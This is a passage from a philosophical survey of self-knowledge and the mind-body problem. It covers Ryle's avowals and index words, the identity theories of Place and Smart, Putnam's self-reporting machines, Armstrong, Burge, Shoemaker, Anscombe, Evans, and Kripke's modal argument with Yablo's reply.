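The claim of parity is weaker for silent thoughts. Ryle said that the pupil can listen to more of his own conversations than anyone else can, because he is also the audience for his unspoken remarks, and he treated this as a difference in the supply of evidence. But the pupil does not hear his unspoken remarks or learn of them by watching what he does. He has a way of knowing about them that nobody else has, which is privileged access in the modest sense, so the ways of finding out about oneself and about others are not always the same. Ryle could consistently accept this kind of privacy, as he did for the tune in a person's head, because it does not make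 anyone infallible.

### Avowals and infallible knowledge

When a person says "I feel bored" or "I feel depressed", we do not ask for her evidence or tell her to look more carefully. Ryle thought this is because such remarks are *avowals*, which express a state of mind in the way a yawn expresses sleepiness, rather than reports of something she has observed. Saying "I feel depressed" in a depressed voice is one of the things depression puts people in the mood to do, and Ryle called it "a piece of conversational moping". We can ask whether the speaker is sincere, but not whether she has observed carefully. A believer in privileged access would instead say that we do not ask for evidence because she has the best possible view of her own mood.

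A person can use her own avowals as evidence of her mood, just as a listener can. She may realise that she is bored by noticing that she keeps saying so, as she may realise that she is sleepy by noticing that she keeps yawning.

An avowal that nobody can correct is different from a belief that cannot be false. Nobody can correct a groan, but that does not make groans infallible reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a comparison from Ryle's later paper "Avowals and Communication". A man who is not a quack doctor is not necessarily a good doctor, because he may not be a doctor at all. Likewise, if "I am in pain" is not open to the usual criticisms of a claim to knowledge, the speaker may have a perfect kind of knowledge, or she may not be claiming knowledge.

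In chapter V, Ryle suggested another source of the belief in infallibility. Nobody can know something erroneously, just as nobody can hit a target unsuccessfully, because we withdraw the word "know" or "hit" when we discover a failure. Some philosophers had concluded from this that people possess special methods that never go wrong. The same reasoning would make a marksman temporarily infallible whenever he hit the target. So "if I know that I am in pain, I cannot be wrong" is true but trivial, since the same holds if I know that the shop is shut.

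If all first-person remarks about pain were pure avowals, the argument from certainty would fail at its first premise, since "this pain is occurring" would not state anything the woman could be certain of. But she can also use such remarks as premises in her reasoning. If her dentist has told her to take a tablet if she is in pain in the morning, she may then think, "I am in pain, so I should take a tablet." A groan could not serve as a premise in this reasoning. And if her sister says "She is in pain", the sisters agree, and the same fact would make them both right.

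According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle later allowed that "I am in pain" can be a description and a complaint at once. A description can be true or false, so one can reasonably ask why sincere speakers are so seldom wrong. The entry defends Ryle by saying that attention to the expressive use is supposed to dissolve this question, not to begin a theory that answers it. That is plausible for a bored or depressed speaker, but it leaves out the most obvious explanation of why a person in pain complains, which is that she feels the pain.

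### "I" and "now"

A child who knows his name, age and nationality may still ask "Who am I?", as though "I" stood for something further that none of these facts describe. Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for the thing that "I" names, because "I" is not a name. He called it an *index word*, a word that indicates something through the circumstances in which a person uses it. "Now" indicates the moment at which someone says it, and "I" indicates whoever says or writes it. When Ryle used "I", he indicated the person others called "Gilbert Ryle", not a second being inside him.

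The use of "I" also varies. In "I am warming myself before the fire", we can replace "myself" with "my body", but not "I". A driver can say "I collided with the pillar-box" when only the car did. But it would be absurd to say "my brain is doing long division" or "my leg is annoyed". Ryle suspected that people had come to describe a person as a body joined to something else because of such absurdities. He thought the absurdities show only that we use "I" in several ways, all of them about one person.

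Ryle also uses the idea of a *higher-order action* to explain why the self seems to slip away whenever I try to catch it. A higher-order action is one we cannot describe without mentioning another action, as we cannot describe a review without mentioning the book. Children learn to mock, report on and scold other people, and later to do these things to themselves. But when I comment on what I have just done, my comment is a new action that it does not itself cover. I can comment on it next, but that second comment will not cover itself either.

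Ryle wrote that self-commentary is "logically condemned to eternal penultimacy". He imagined a singing-master who criticises a pupil by mimicking each note with exaggerations. If the master tries to treat his own singing in the same way, including the notes he sings in self-mockery, he never gets past the first word of his song. However fast he goes, there is always one noise he has not yet mimicked. He can mimic any particular noise, and will mimic that one next, but doing so makes another.

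This would explain why Hume could describe his perceptions and still feel that he had left something out. He had left out his current act of describing, which he could have described a moment later. The latest act is always still undescribed, but there is no permanently hidden self. This also explains why I find it easier to believe that someone could have predicted what I did yesterday than to predict what I am about to think. My prediction may change what I do, and I cannot include its effects among my evidence.

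Ryle was still working on this theme two years before he died, when he prepared a lecture on the "uncatchableness" of mental acts. In it he tried to explain why introspectionists and behaviourists both fail to catch them. Khashaba (2006) discusses the lecture, first published in 2000, in *WHERE IS I?*.

The singing-master is a good model for mimicry, because an imitation has to be a different noise from the original, but the principle may not hold for every comment. If I say "I am now speaking English", my remark is about my speaking, which includes the remark itself. Ryle's index words make such remarks easy to produce, and the letter about the late train was another example. In the 1980s, Burge based an account of self-knowledge on thoughts that refer to themselves.

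### The cogito as a remark with an index word

Ryle did not apply any of this to the cogito in *The Concept of Mind*, and the book's index has no entry for it. But his account of "I" suggests a reading, which I will call Rylean only in the sense that it can be reconstructed from what he wrote:

1. Whenever someone says "I", the word indicates the person who says it.
2. Nobody can say anything without existing.
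3. So whoever says "I exist" says something true.

The certainty of "I exist" comes from how the word "I" works. The word "now" works similarly. Nobody can be wrong in saying "The present moment is now", but it would be silly to conclude that besides Tuesday afternoon there is another moment, called Now, whose existence is beyond doubt. "I exist" is just as certain, and it gives no better reason to believe in a being other than the person speaking. When Descartes said it, he spoke truly about René Descartes, a man with a body.

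Hintikka also thought that the cogito depends on who is speaking, and the Rylean reading explains why that matters without treating "I do not exist" as a failed attempt to persuade anyone. It also answers Lichtenberg and Russell, who distrusted the "I" because they could find nothing in experience for it to name. If "I" is not a name, Descartes could keep it, and "I am thinking" would be more informative than "there are thoughts" because it indicates whose thoughts they are.

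A Cartesian will object that Descartes was supposing that he had no mouth and no pen. Ryle explained "I" as indicating the person from whom the noise or written mark comes, and he described the spoken or written word as "bodily annexed" to what it indicates. If that is essential to the word, then anyone who uses "I" has a body, and the reading begs the question. To avoid this, we can let "I" indicate whoever thinks the sentence, aloud or silently. "I exist" is then safe even within Descartes's doubt, but the rule for the word leaves open whether the thinker has a body.

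Ryle's singing-master example also creates a tension for the Rylean reading of the cogito. If a comment could never be about itself, Descartes's "I am thinking" could be about his earlier thoughts but not the one he was then having, and a deceiver might have planted his memory of the earlier ones. The cogito is most secure when the thought counts as an example of the thinking it mentions. So a defender of the Rylean reading should keep Ryle's account of index words but restrict his claim about comments.

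Even then, the rule for "I" covers only the thinker version of the argument. It explains why the woman cannot be wrong in thinking "I exist", and why she learns nothing from this about what she is made of. Her certainty that her tooth aches has a different source, because no rule for the word "I" guarantees that she is in pain.

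## After Ryle, 1950 to 1988: inner states return as brain states

Ryle conceded that nobody can be wrong about a pain through carelessness, but he never explained what a pain is. Two British philosophers, Stuart Hampshire in his 1950 review of *The Concept of Mind* and A. J. Ayer in "An Honest Ghost?" (1970), objected that silent thoughts and mental images, as well as pains, remain private episodes even after Ryle's analysis.

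According to Dennett, the question of what Rodin's *Thinker* is doing troubled Ryle for the rest of his life. A man in that pose would look the same whether he was planning a chess move or worrying about a debt. Ryle accepted that the man might be talking to himself, but he also saw that some thinking is not in words, and that people sometimes talk to themselves instead of thinking. He wrote a series of papers on the question, none of which entirely satisfied him.

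Ryle's defenders can accept that private episodes such as silent sums and aches occur, and deny that they undermine his argument about the public meaning of mental words. A child learns to add aloud and on paper before she learns to add silently. Her teacher understands the word "adding" without hearing the silent sums, and can check them by asking for the answer.

But once we accept that an ache is an episode, and not just a readiness to groan, we can ask whether it is a physical episode. Although Ryle thought this question rested on a category mistake, two philosophers in Australia thought it had an answer.

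### An ache as a process in the brain

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), U. T. Place agreed with Ryle that knowing, believing, wanting and intending are dispositions to behave in certain ways. But he thought that pains, dreams, mental images and the way things look and sound were "an intractable residue" that required inner processes. He assumed, without claiming to know, that every behaviourist account of them would fail, and asked whether dualism followed.

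Many philosophers thought sensations could not be brain processes, because statements about sensations don't mean the same thing as statements about brains. People can describe their aches without knowing that they have a brain, they check the two kinds of statement in different ways, and "he is in pain but nothing is going on in his brain" is not a contradiction. Place accepted these reasons but rejected the conclusion. He replied that "a square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but we have to look to find out whether "his table is an old packing case" is true. We can say without contradiction that a man has a table and no packing case, yet his table may be a packing case and nothing else. Place thought "consciousness is a process in the brain" was a claim of this second kind, and a reasonable scientific hypothesis.

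Correlation alone is not enough evidence that an ache is a brain process. The tides correlate with the moon's phases, but nobody thinks that a record of the tides is a record of the phases. Place proposed that we treat two sets of observations as observations of the same event when the scientific account directly explains the everyday observation. We say that lightning *is* the movement of electric charges through the air because that movement produces the light that people report as a flash. The moon does not directly explain the reading on a tide gauge, because the gauge responds to the water that the moon raises. By Place's test, an ache is a brain process if what happens in the woman's brain explains what she reports when she looks inward.

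Descartes's critics had pointed out that, for all she knows, the ache might be a brain state. Place went further and described how scientists could find out. But his test cannot rule out epiphenomenalism, the view that conscious states are non-physical by-products of the brain that have no effects of their own. Epiphenomenalists expect the brain to explain every report anyone makes, so they will accept that the explanation is complete and still say that the ache is something else.

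### The green patch that is nowhere

If you stare at a red square and then look at a white wall, you will seem to see a green patch. Since nothing on the wall or in your brain is green, the patch can seem to exist in a private space that physics does not cover.

Place called this the "phenomenological fallacy", the mistake of supposing that when we describe how things look or feel, we are listing the properties of objects on a kind of inner cinema screen. He thought it got the order of learning backwards, because we first learn to call leaves and curtains green, and only later learn to describe our experiences by mentioning the things that normally cause them. Someone who reports a green after-image is saying that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when she looks at something green. Her report can be true without anything being green. Similarly, to explain why a stationary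 light seems to move, a physiologist would have to find the kind of brain process that normally occurs when a light really moves, but would not need to find anything moving in the brain.

Place's diagnosis does away with the green patch, much as Ryle's 1956 paper did away with "sense-impressions", but it explains less about a toothache. An after-image makes it seem that there is a green patch where there is none, but a person whose tooth turns out to be healthy still has the ache. Place can say that she is having the sort of experience that a decayed tooth normally causes, but he still has to explain what that experience is.

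Place later recalled that his 1956 paper grew out of debates at the University of Adelaide, where his colleague C. B. Martin was determined to challenge everything he said. They debated whether people can be wrong when they describe their sensations, a question the paper hardly mentions. J. J. C. Smart, who had taken part in the debates, addressed it in 1959.

### Reporting something without knowing what it is

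In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) argued that a person who says "I am in pain" is reporting a brain process. He was drawn to a view he found in Wittgenstein, on which saying this is a sophisticated sort of wince. That view resembles Ryle's account of avowals, and it would have suited Smart because a wince reports nothing, so the question of what it reports does not arise. But he thought that the person is also making a genuine report.

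An obvious objection to identifying sensations with brain states is that an illiterate peasant can talk about his aches while knowing nothing about his brain. He may even believe, as Aristotle did, that the brain cools the body. Smart replied with the example of Venus, which people called the Evening Star at dusk and the Morning Star at dawn. People who had never seen the Morning Star could still talk about the Evening Star, and they would be talking about the same planet. In the same way, the peasant can talk about lightning without having heard of electricity. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, also denied that pain must be different from a brain state just because a person can know about one and not the other.

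The masked man example showed the same thing. But this raises a harder question, which Smart credited to the philosopher Max Black. The late risers recognise Venus by its brightness at dusk, and the early risers recognise it by a different property. If the woman can recognise the same process either as an ache or as brain activity, the process seems to need two properties as well, and its painfulness does not appear in any description of the brain. The result would be property dualism. Smart thought this was the subtlest of the objections, and he was least confident of his answer to it.

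He answered that reports of experience are *topic-neutral*, meaning that they leave open whether the thing reported is physical. When I say that I have an orange after-image, I mean roughly that something is going on in me like what goes on when my eyes are open, the light is good and there is an orange in front of me. The woman's report would be that something is going on in her like what goes on when a tooth decays. Similarly, I can truly say "someone is in the room" when the doctor is there, even if I have never heard of doctors, and that someone is the doctor, not a second person. On Smart's account, the woman is sure of her ache while ignorant of her brain because her report does not specify what kind of process the ache is.

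This works only if people can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and Smart was not sure that they could. It seems to happen with faces, since I may see at once that two strangers are sisters without knowing that it is because of their jaws. But the woman can say that today's ache is like yesterday's in that both throb and both hurt. She could also recognise a strange new ache when it came back the next day, even if she knew of no typical cause for it. Smart's formula mentions only the usual causes of an experience, so it has trouble with this case. Many later physicalists therefore appealed instead to phenomenal concepts, which a person uses to think of an experience by having it or recalling it.

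### A rule that Smith's word goes

Smart also considered a version of the argument from certainty, according to which I cannot be wrong if I sincerely report an after-image and make no verbal mistake, but I can be wrong about any brain process. He replied that this shows only that we talk about experiences and brain processes differently. Until scientists have a much better theory of the brain, he argued, the only way to tell what Smith is experiencing is to ask him, so we have adopted a rule that "(normally) what Smith says goes".

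Cricket has a similar rule about umpires. Their decisions were final long before cameras could check them, but nobody thought umpires had perfect eyesight, and the authorities could change the rule when better evidence became available. In Alston's terms, Smart's rule makes Smith incorrigible but not infallible. It would also explain why people in 1959 were so sure that others could not overrule them, while allowing that a future brain scanner might do so.

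The rule explains why other people defer to the woman, but not why she is certain. If she were alone on an island, with nobody to defer to her, she would be just as certain that her tooth ached.

### Putnam's machine

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a mechanism. He used the idea of a Turing machine, an abstract computer that works along a tape one square at a time and follows a fixed table of instructions. Hensel (2008), in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, gives a very simple one. It has one working state, S1, and the table for that state has two entries:

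- If the square contains 1, leave it, move one square to the right and stay in S1.
- If the square contains 0, replace it with 1 and stop.

If the tape reads 1110 and the machine starts at the left, it passes the three 1s, changes the 0 to a 1 and stops, leaving 1111. So it adds one more 1 to a row of 1s. The table defines S1 completely, without reference to valves, cogs or any other physical part. Putnam called a state of this kind a *logical* state. He called a physical state of the machine, such as a particular switch being on, a *structural* state.

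Putnam (1960), in *Minds and Machines*, imagined a machine that can answer questions about itself. Suppose its table makes it print "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A. The question "How does the machine ascertain that it is in state A?" is then as odd as "How do I know that I have a pain?" Being in state A makes the machine print the sentence, so it does not check anything first. But we can sensibly ask how it ascertains that switch 105 is on, because it needs sensors or a theory of its own wiring to do so.

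Suppose that state A occurs exactly when switch 105 is on. The machine could argue that state A is not a state of its circuits, because it knows immediately that it is in state A but does not know immediately that switch 105 is on. An engineer with the wiring diagram would not agree. Putnam wrote that a philosopher who uses the same argument about people must be ready to "hug the souls of Turing machines to his philosophical bosom".

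Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, extended the story to a community of robots who do not know what they are made of. A robot that learns that something it called red was not red will say "well, it looked red". But it will never say that something only *looked as if it looked* red, because any state it cannot tell apart from looking red counts as looking red. Putnam concluded that this is why "it looks red" seems incorrigible, for robots and for us, and that we do not need to suppose anyone has "direct access" to an inner object. Some of his robots commit the fallacy Place identified, arguing that because they see something red during an illusion and none of their switches is red, the red thing must be something else.

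The Australian philosopher Kurt Baier objected that a robot's internal state merely causes it to speak, whereas a person says that something looks red because she *knows* she is having the sensation. Putnam replied that a robot could have a further state that plays the same part in its behaviour as knowledge does in ours. He was claiming only that the same arguments are open to the robot, so he left open whether it would really know anything or be conscious.

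This shows that a purely physical thing could report some of its states without evidence and others only with evidence, but not that the woman's certainty consists only of such reports. The machine would print "I am in state A" even if there were nothing it was like to be in that state. A dualist will say that the woman is certain of her ache because it hurts, not because she is ready to report it.

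Putnam did not think he had proved physicalism, and Hensel points out that in 1960 he made no positive claim about what the mind is. In his later papers Putnam developed functionalism, the theory that what makes something a pain is how it is causally related to stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. On this theory, robots built from different materials could have the same sensation, so the sensation cannot be identical to the switch that one of them uses. Putnam wrote that materialism is false for robots if it means that there are no "nonphysical" attributes, but he meant only that these attributes need not be described in the language of physics. Two robots that matched in every switch and wire would still be in the same logical state, so the physical facts could determine everything about them. The American philosopher Richard Rorty, who held that incorrigibility is what makes a state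 mental, argued in *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* that the idea of a functional state does not by itself clarify the idea of a mental state.

### Armstrong: a scanner can be wrong

Baier had argued in 1962 that if a pain is a brain process, a person might seem to herself to be in pain when she is not. Most philosophers of the time thought that impossible, so he took the argument to refute Smart. David Armstrong agreed that materialism had this consequence, and accepted it. In his 1963 paper, he denied that introspective knowledge is "incorrigible". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he meant what philosophers now usually call infallible.

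Armstrong held that introspection is a process in which the brain scans itself. As *Introspection and Distinctness* explains, he argued against infallibility on the ground that an introspective belief is distinct from the state it is about. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. My belief that I am in pain and the pain itself are two distinct states.
2. If two states are distinct, either could occur without the other.
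3. So I could believe that I am in pain when I am not.

Armstrong thought a mental state could no more be aware of itself than a man could eat himself up. One scan may be the object of another, but the brain's capacity is finite, so the series has to end in a scan that is not itself scanned. This is Ryle's outermost "onion-skin", of which nobody is conscious. Armstrong's theory of consciousness includes this layer, which Ryle had used to attack a theory of consciousness.

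He also argued from the time it takes to say "I am in pain now". When I begin the sentence, I cannot be sure that the pain will last until I finish it, and when I finish, I have to remember how I felt when I began. So it is hard to say which moment I am supposed to be infallible about. This is a fair point about sentences, but it is less clear that it applies to thoughts, which may not have to be spelled out word by word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes introspection as a way of learning about states that are going on now, "or perhaps very recently past". If we let the woman's certainty cover the very recent past as well, the argument weakens it very little.

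Line 2 of the main argument is not generally true. A footprint and the foot that made it are two things, but nothing could be a footprint unless a foot had made it. Perhaps nothing would count as the belief that I am in pain unless a pain had produced it. Armstrong could answer that, without the pain, there could still be a state just like that belief, which I could not tell apart from it, as a mark in the sand could look just like a footprint though no foot had made it. That seems right for many beliefs, but the two sides' dispute is over whether it is right for the belief that I am in severe pain.

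The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker rejected line 1. He argued that an introspective belief is not distinct from the state it is about, so introspection cannot be one state scanning another. A physicalist can accept this too. If the woman's belief that she is in pain is a brain process that contains the pain as a part, she could not have the belief without the pain, just as two people could not shake hands without hands. So Baier was wrong to think that someone who identifies pains with brain processes has to admit that people can be mistaken about their pains, although Armstrong accepted this.

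If Armstrong is right, the woman could be wrong about her ache, and her knowledge of it differs only in degree from her knowledge of her tooth. But the possibility of error gives her no reason to think she is mistaken, just as a driver has no reason to doubt a good fuel gauge merely because it could be wrong.

### Burge: a thought that contains its own object

In at least one kind of case, there is no gap between the belief and its object. In "Individualism and Self-Knowledge" (1988), the American philosopher Tyler Burge discussed thoughts such as "I am now thinking that the trains are late". Here "thinking" means only having the thought in mind, whether or not I believe it. The explanation of why I cannot be wrong is short:

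1. I think: I am now thinking that the trains are late.
2. I cannot think this without thinking of the trains as late, because that thought is part of the larger one.
3. So I am thinking that the trains are late, and the larger thought is true.

I can describe the smaller thought without inspecting it, so faulty inspection cannot make my description wrong. The larger thought makes itself true, as Hintikka had said of "I exist", but it also specifies *what* I am thinking, so Burge extended the cogito's certainty to the content of the thought.

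Ryle had held that no comment can be about itself. In his example, a singing-master who tries to mimic each of his own notes is always one note behind. Burge's thought avoids this lag because it includes the smaller thought rather than imitating it afterward. Ryle may still be right that no commentary on myself is ever complete. "I am now thinking that the trains are late" does not mention that I am thinking it wearily, and if I add that, I have a new thought about which there is more to say. But a comment can be about itself without covering everything about itself, which is enough for the cogito.

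Burge's main concern was a puzzle about what our thoughts depend on. On an imagined planet otherwise just like ours, the clear liquid in the lakes and taps is a different chemical that looks and tastes like water. Burge held that when people there say "water is wet", they are not thinking about water, because they have never had any contact with it. What I think therefore depends partly on my physical surroundings, so it might seem that I would have to do some chemistry to find out what I think.

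Burge replied that I would not. Whatever makes my thought a thought about water also makes the larger thought, "I am now thinking that water is wet", a thought about water, so the two always match. I can therefore be certain of what I am thinking without knowing the chemical facts that make it that thought and not another. If Burge is right about the other planet, being certain of a thought does not reveal everything essential to it, and the thought can depend on things whose existence I can doubt. Descartes inferred from the certainty of his thinking that it was independent of bodies. On Burge's account, that inference fails even for the most secure thoughts.

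He did not extend the account to sensations. Thinking "I am now thinking of an ache" makes it true, but thinking "I now have an ache" does not, since I can think that without being in pain. The account also does not apply to hopes, or to what I was thinking a minute ago. It lets the woman with the toothache be certain of her thoughts about the ache, but not of the ache itself.

### Whose toothache it is

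She can also be sure that the ache is hers. Suppose her dentist shows her an X-ray of a cracked molar, and she says "I have a cracked molar". If the dentist picked up another patient's X-ray, she is right that someone has a cracked molar but wrong about who. She cannot make this mistake when she says "I have a toothache". It would be absurd for her to wonder whether the ache she feels might be someone else's.

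Wittgenstein had a similar example. After an accident, I might feel a pain in my arm, see my neighbour's broken arm beside me and mistake it for mine, but I do not have to recognise anyone to say that I have a toothache. Brinck (1998), in *Self-Identification and Self-Reference*, sets out Wittgenstein's distinction between two uses of "I". I use it as an *object* in "I have broken my arm", where I may have the wrong person, and as a *subject* in "I think it will rain", where I cannot make that mistake.

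In 1968 Shoemaker turned this into a definition, which *Immunity to Error as an Artefact of Transition Between Representational Media* discusses. A statement "*a* is F" is open to *error through misidentification* if the speaker could know that some particular thing is F and be mistaken only in taking that thing to be *a*. Some statements with "I" are immune to this error. Shoemaker credited the idea to Wittgenstein, but Wiseman (2019), in *The Misidentification of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that Wittgenstein's work contains no version of Shoemaker's thesis.

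The woman can have this kind of immunity without being infallible. She may be wrong that her ache is throbbing, but she will not be wrong about whose it is. This is because she feels only her own aches, so she never has to work out whose ache she is feeling and cannot make a mistake in doing so.

Shoemaker argued that a dualist could not explain her certainty about herself by saying that she observes her own soul directly. If I looked inward and found a self, I would still have to recognise it as *me*, which would require finding some feature in it that I already knew I had. If I knew that I had this feature only because I had recognised myself on some earlier occasion, the same question would arise about that occasion. So some of what I know about myself cannot depend on recognising anything, and we do not need an inner object to explain the certainty. The argument also explains how Hume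 could fail to find a self among his perceptions without doubting that they were his.

### Anscombe, Evans and whether "I" refers

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a more radical conclusion in "The First Person" (1975). She thought that if "I" does refer to something, Descartes was right about what it refers to. Imagine that I am floating in a tank, unable to see, hear or speak, and with my whole body numb. I can still think "I won't let this happen again". Her argument was roughly this:

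1. If "I" refers to something, its success is guaranteed. It cannot fail to refer, and I cannot take the wrong thing to be what it refers to.
2. In the tank I have no awareness of my body, but the guarantee still holds.
3. So "I" would have to refer to something that is present to me whenever I think "I", and only a Cartesian ego could meet this condition.
4. But nothing could assure me that the same ego was present each time, or that there was only one.
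5. So "I" does not refer to anything.

On Anscombe's view, I never pick out the wrong thing with "I" because I do not pick out anything with it. Her conclusion resembles Lichtenberg's, but she did not want to replace "I think" with "it thinks". She held that her remark "I am sitting" was true if the body that other people called Elizabeth Anscombe was sitting.

Anscombe's claim that "I" does not refer is hard to accept. If I say "I am hungry" and you say of me "he is hungry", we seem to be saying the same thing about the same person. An obvious reply, which Anscombe anticipated, is that "I" is guaranteed to refer because, as Ryle had suggested, the rule for the word is that it refers to whoever uses it. She imagined people who each have the letter "A" marked on their wrists and use "A" to report on themselves, based on watching their own bodies and on what others tell them. Each uses "A"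 to refer to himself, but they might have no self-consciousness. So she thought that the rule leaves out what is special about "I". This is a good objection to treating the rule as a full account of self-consciousness, but it does not show that the rule fails to give "I" a reference.

Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher who died in 1980, tried to supply what the rule leaves out. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he argued that I can think of myself as "I" because I am ready to treat certain information as about me. When I can tell without looking that my legs are crossed, I do not first discover that *someone's* legs are crossed and then ask whether they are mine. Wittgenstein had listed "the wind is blowing in my hair" as a use of "I" as object, but when I feel the wind, I do not have to identify a person, so I cannot misidentify one. Immunity to this error therefore applies to some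 physical facts about me as well as to my aches and thoughts, which naturally suggests that "I" refers to a thing with legs and hair.

Evans could then reject line 3 of Anscombe's argument. In the tank I receive no information from my body, but if such information came back, I would still treat it as information about me. I am thinking of a living human being, even though that human being is not present to my mind in any way.

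A dualist can object that I might get the same information from someone else's body. If a surgeon connected my nerves to my neighbour's legs, I might think that my legs were crossed when only his were. But if the surgeon connected the woman to her sister's bad tooth, the ache she felt would still be her own. So claims about legs are immune only while a person is normally connected to her own body, whereas claims about aches seem to be immune in any circumstances. This difference does not revive Anscombe's argument for an ego, because the woman can be an animal even if any ache she feels must be her own. But the dualist can still say that she is related to her legs and to her aches in different ways.

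### The case for physicalism has to come from elsewhere

Together, these accounts explain much of what Descartes was certain of without assuming that a non-physical object exists. Burge explains why I cannot be wrong about what I am thinking now, Shoemaker why I cannot be wrong about who is thinking it, and Evans how the thinker might be a human being whom I could think of even in the tank.

A dualist can accept all of them. The rule for "I" would work just as well for a soul, and a soul that thought Burge's thought would also be right. Putnam's table does not specify what the machine is made of, so an immaterial thing could in principle pass through the same series of states. But if people would have this certainty whether or not their minds were physical, it is not evidence that their minds are not physical.

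The ache itself is a harder case, because Smart and Armstrong argued that a person is not infallible about it. If someone finds it incredible that the woman could be wrong about whether she is hurting, these arguments give a reason to reconsider, but they do not explain how she could be infallible.

Smart based his physicalism on simplicity, not on any account of certainty. He thought experiments could show that sensations correlate with processes in the brain rather than the heart or liver, but that no conceivable experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism. He compared the dispute to one over the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth about six thousand years ago, complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence could refute that theory, but scientists reject it because it leaves millions of facts about the rocks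 unexplained. Smart thought dualism had the same fault, because it needs many extra laws to connect sensations with the brain. Each would link a sensation such as an ache to an arrangement of billions of neurons, whereas he expected the basic laws of nature to be about simple things.

This is a reason to prefer physicalism if it and dualism account for the same facts equally well. Smart said as much, and he admitted that his confidence was "largely a confession of faith". A property dualist will deny that they do, because she thinks how an ache feels is one of the facts, and that leaving it out does not make a theory simpler in any useful sense.

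## The argument rebuilt since 1970: conceivability and the nature of experience

Place and Smart thought that sensations are brain processes, but that this might have turned out otherwise. They could therefore grant that pain without a brain is possible and still deny that it ever occurs. In lectures at Princeton in January 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that this position is inconsistent.

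Kripke's argument, like that of the *Sixth Meditation*, relies on whether one thing could exist without another rather than on what anyone can doubt, so it avoids the masked man objection.

### Identities that could not have been otherwise

In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) called a term a *rigid designator* if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because somebody else might have invented them. So "Franklin is the inventor of bifocals" is true but could have been false.

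An identity between two rigid designators could not have been false. Writing □ for "it is necessary that", the proof is:

1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, so □(*a* = *a*).
2. If *a* = *b*, whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*.
3. It is true of *a* that it is necessarily identical with *a*.
4. Therefore, if *a* = *b*, then □(*a* = *b*).

Line 2 is Leibniz's law. People had to study the sky to discover that the Evening Star is the Morning Star. But if both phrases name Venus, there is no possible situation in which they name two planets, because Venus could not have failed to be Venus.

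Kripke took "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" to be rigid as well. He admitted that he knew almost nothing about C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, but the argument applies equally to any other physical candidate. If pain *is* C-fibre stimulation, neither could occur without the other. A physicalist therefore contradicts himself if he says that they are the same thing but that one could occur without the other.

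Smart could use his topic-neutral account to reply that being a pain may be an accidental property of a brain state, as being an inventor was an accidental property of Franklin. The brain state could then have occurred without being a pain. Kripke thought this was absurd. Franklin could have lived without inventing anything, but the ache the woman feels now could not have existed without being an ache, or without being a sensation at all. Smart cannot reply that this sounds absurd only because we have described the state as an ache, since "That inventor might never have invented anything" describes Franklin as an inventor and still sounds true.

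### Whatever feels like pain is pain

The physicalist can still say that pain without C-fibre stimulation only *seems* possible. Kripke agreed that such illusions occur. For example, it seems that heat might not have been the motion of molecules, but if it is, it could not have been anything else.

He explained the illusion by pointing out that we recognise heat by the sensation it causes in us. There could have been creatures who got that sensation from something other than moving molecules. When we imagine them, we imagine something else that feels like heat, and we wrongly describe it as heat without molecular motion.

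To explain away the apparent possibility of pain without C-fibre stimulation in the same way, we would need to imagine something that felt like pain but was not pain. Kripke's argument is roughly this:

1. If pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could occur without the other.
2. It seems possible for one to occur without the other.
3. We could explain this away, as we do with heat, only if something could feel like pain without being pain, or be pain without feeling like it.
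4. Whatever feels like pain is pain, and whatever is pain feels like pain.
5. So we cannot explain it away as we do with heat, and unless there is some other explanation, pain is not C-fibre stimulation.

Kripke also made the point by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only had to set molecules moving. Making creatures that could feel the heat was a further task, and the earth could have been hot without them. To create C-fibre stimulation, God only had to make creatures with working C-fibres. But it seems that he had to do something more to make them feel the stimulation as pain rather than as a tickle or nothing at all. If that was a further task, the pain and the stimulation are not the same thing.

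Self-knowledge enters the argument at line 4. The same thought made the woman with the toothache certain that she was in pain even if she was dreaming, since an ache in a dream still hurts. But line 4 is about pains and how they feel, not about whether her beliefs about them are always true. She could judge a steady ache to be throbbing without affecting Kripke's argument, which needs less self-knowledge than Descartes claimed.

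The weak point is the end of line 5. Kripke himself said that the failure of the usual explanations does not prove that no explanation is available. In *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), Joseph Levine argued that Kripke's intuition is important but supports a conclusion about knowledge, not about what exists. Once we know that heat is molecular motion, we can see why heat has the effects it does, but being told that pain is C-fibre stimulation does not show us why that stimulation should feel the way it does. Levine called this the explanatory gap, and it could exist even if pain were C-fibre stimulation.

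### When conceiving is evidence

Line 2 of Kripke's argument also raises Arnauld's question of how far we can trust what seems possible. Shoemaker raised it against the argument that I can conceive of myself without a body and so could exist without one. In a passage quoted in Stephen Yablo's *The real distinction between mind and body*, Shoemaker says that this argument confuses two kinds of possibility. My existing without a body is compatible with what I *know* about my nature, but it doesn't follow that my nature allows it. Similarly, before I do the division, 1,001 might be prime for all I know, but it is 7 × 11 × 13 and could not have been prime.

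Yablo agreed that conceiving can mislead, but he thought the objection would also rule out ordinary knowledge of what is possible. In his view, we know that we could have been born a day later, or could have existed if nobody had built the Washington Monument, only by conceiving of these things and finding no difficulty. We could not know them if we first had to show that we knew our whole essence.

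Arnauld also relied on what he could conceive. When Leibniz suggested that everything that happens to a person belongs to that person's essence, Arnauld replied that he could think of himself taking a certain journey or not taking it, and was sure he would be himself either way.

Yablo compared conceiving to seeing. If I see ducks on a pond, I may believe that there are ducks there, unless I have some reason to suspect that they are decoys. The bare possibility of decoys is not a reason. Likewise, if I can conceive of a situation *p*, I may believe that *p* is possible unless someone produces a *defeater*. This is a proposition *q* for which there is a significant chance that:

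- *q* is true;
- if *q* is true, *p* is impossible; and
- I can conceive of *p* only because I deny or do not know one of these things.

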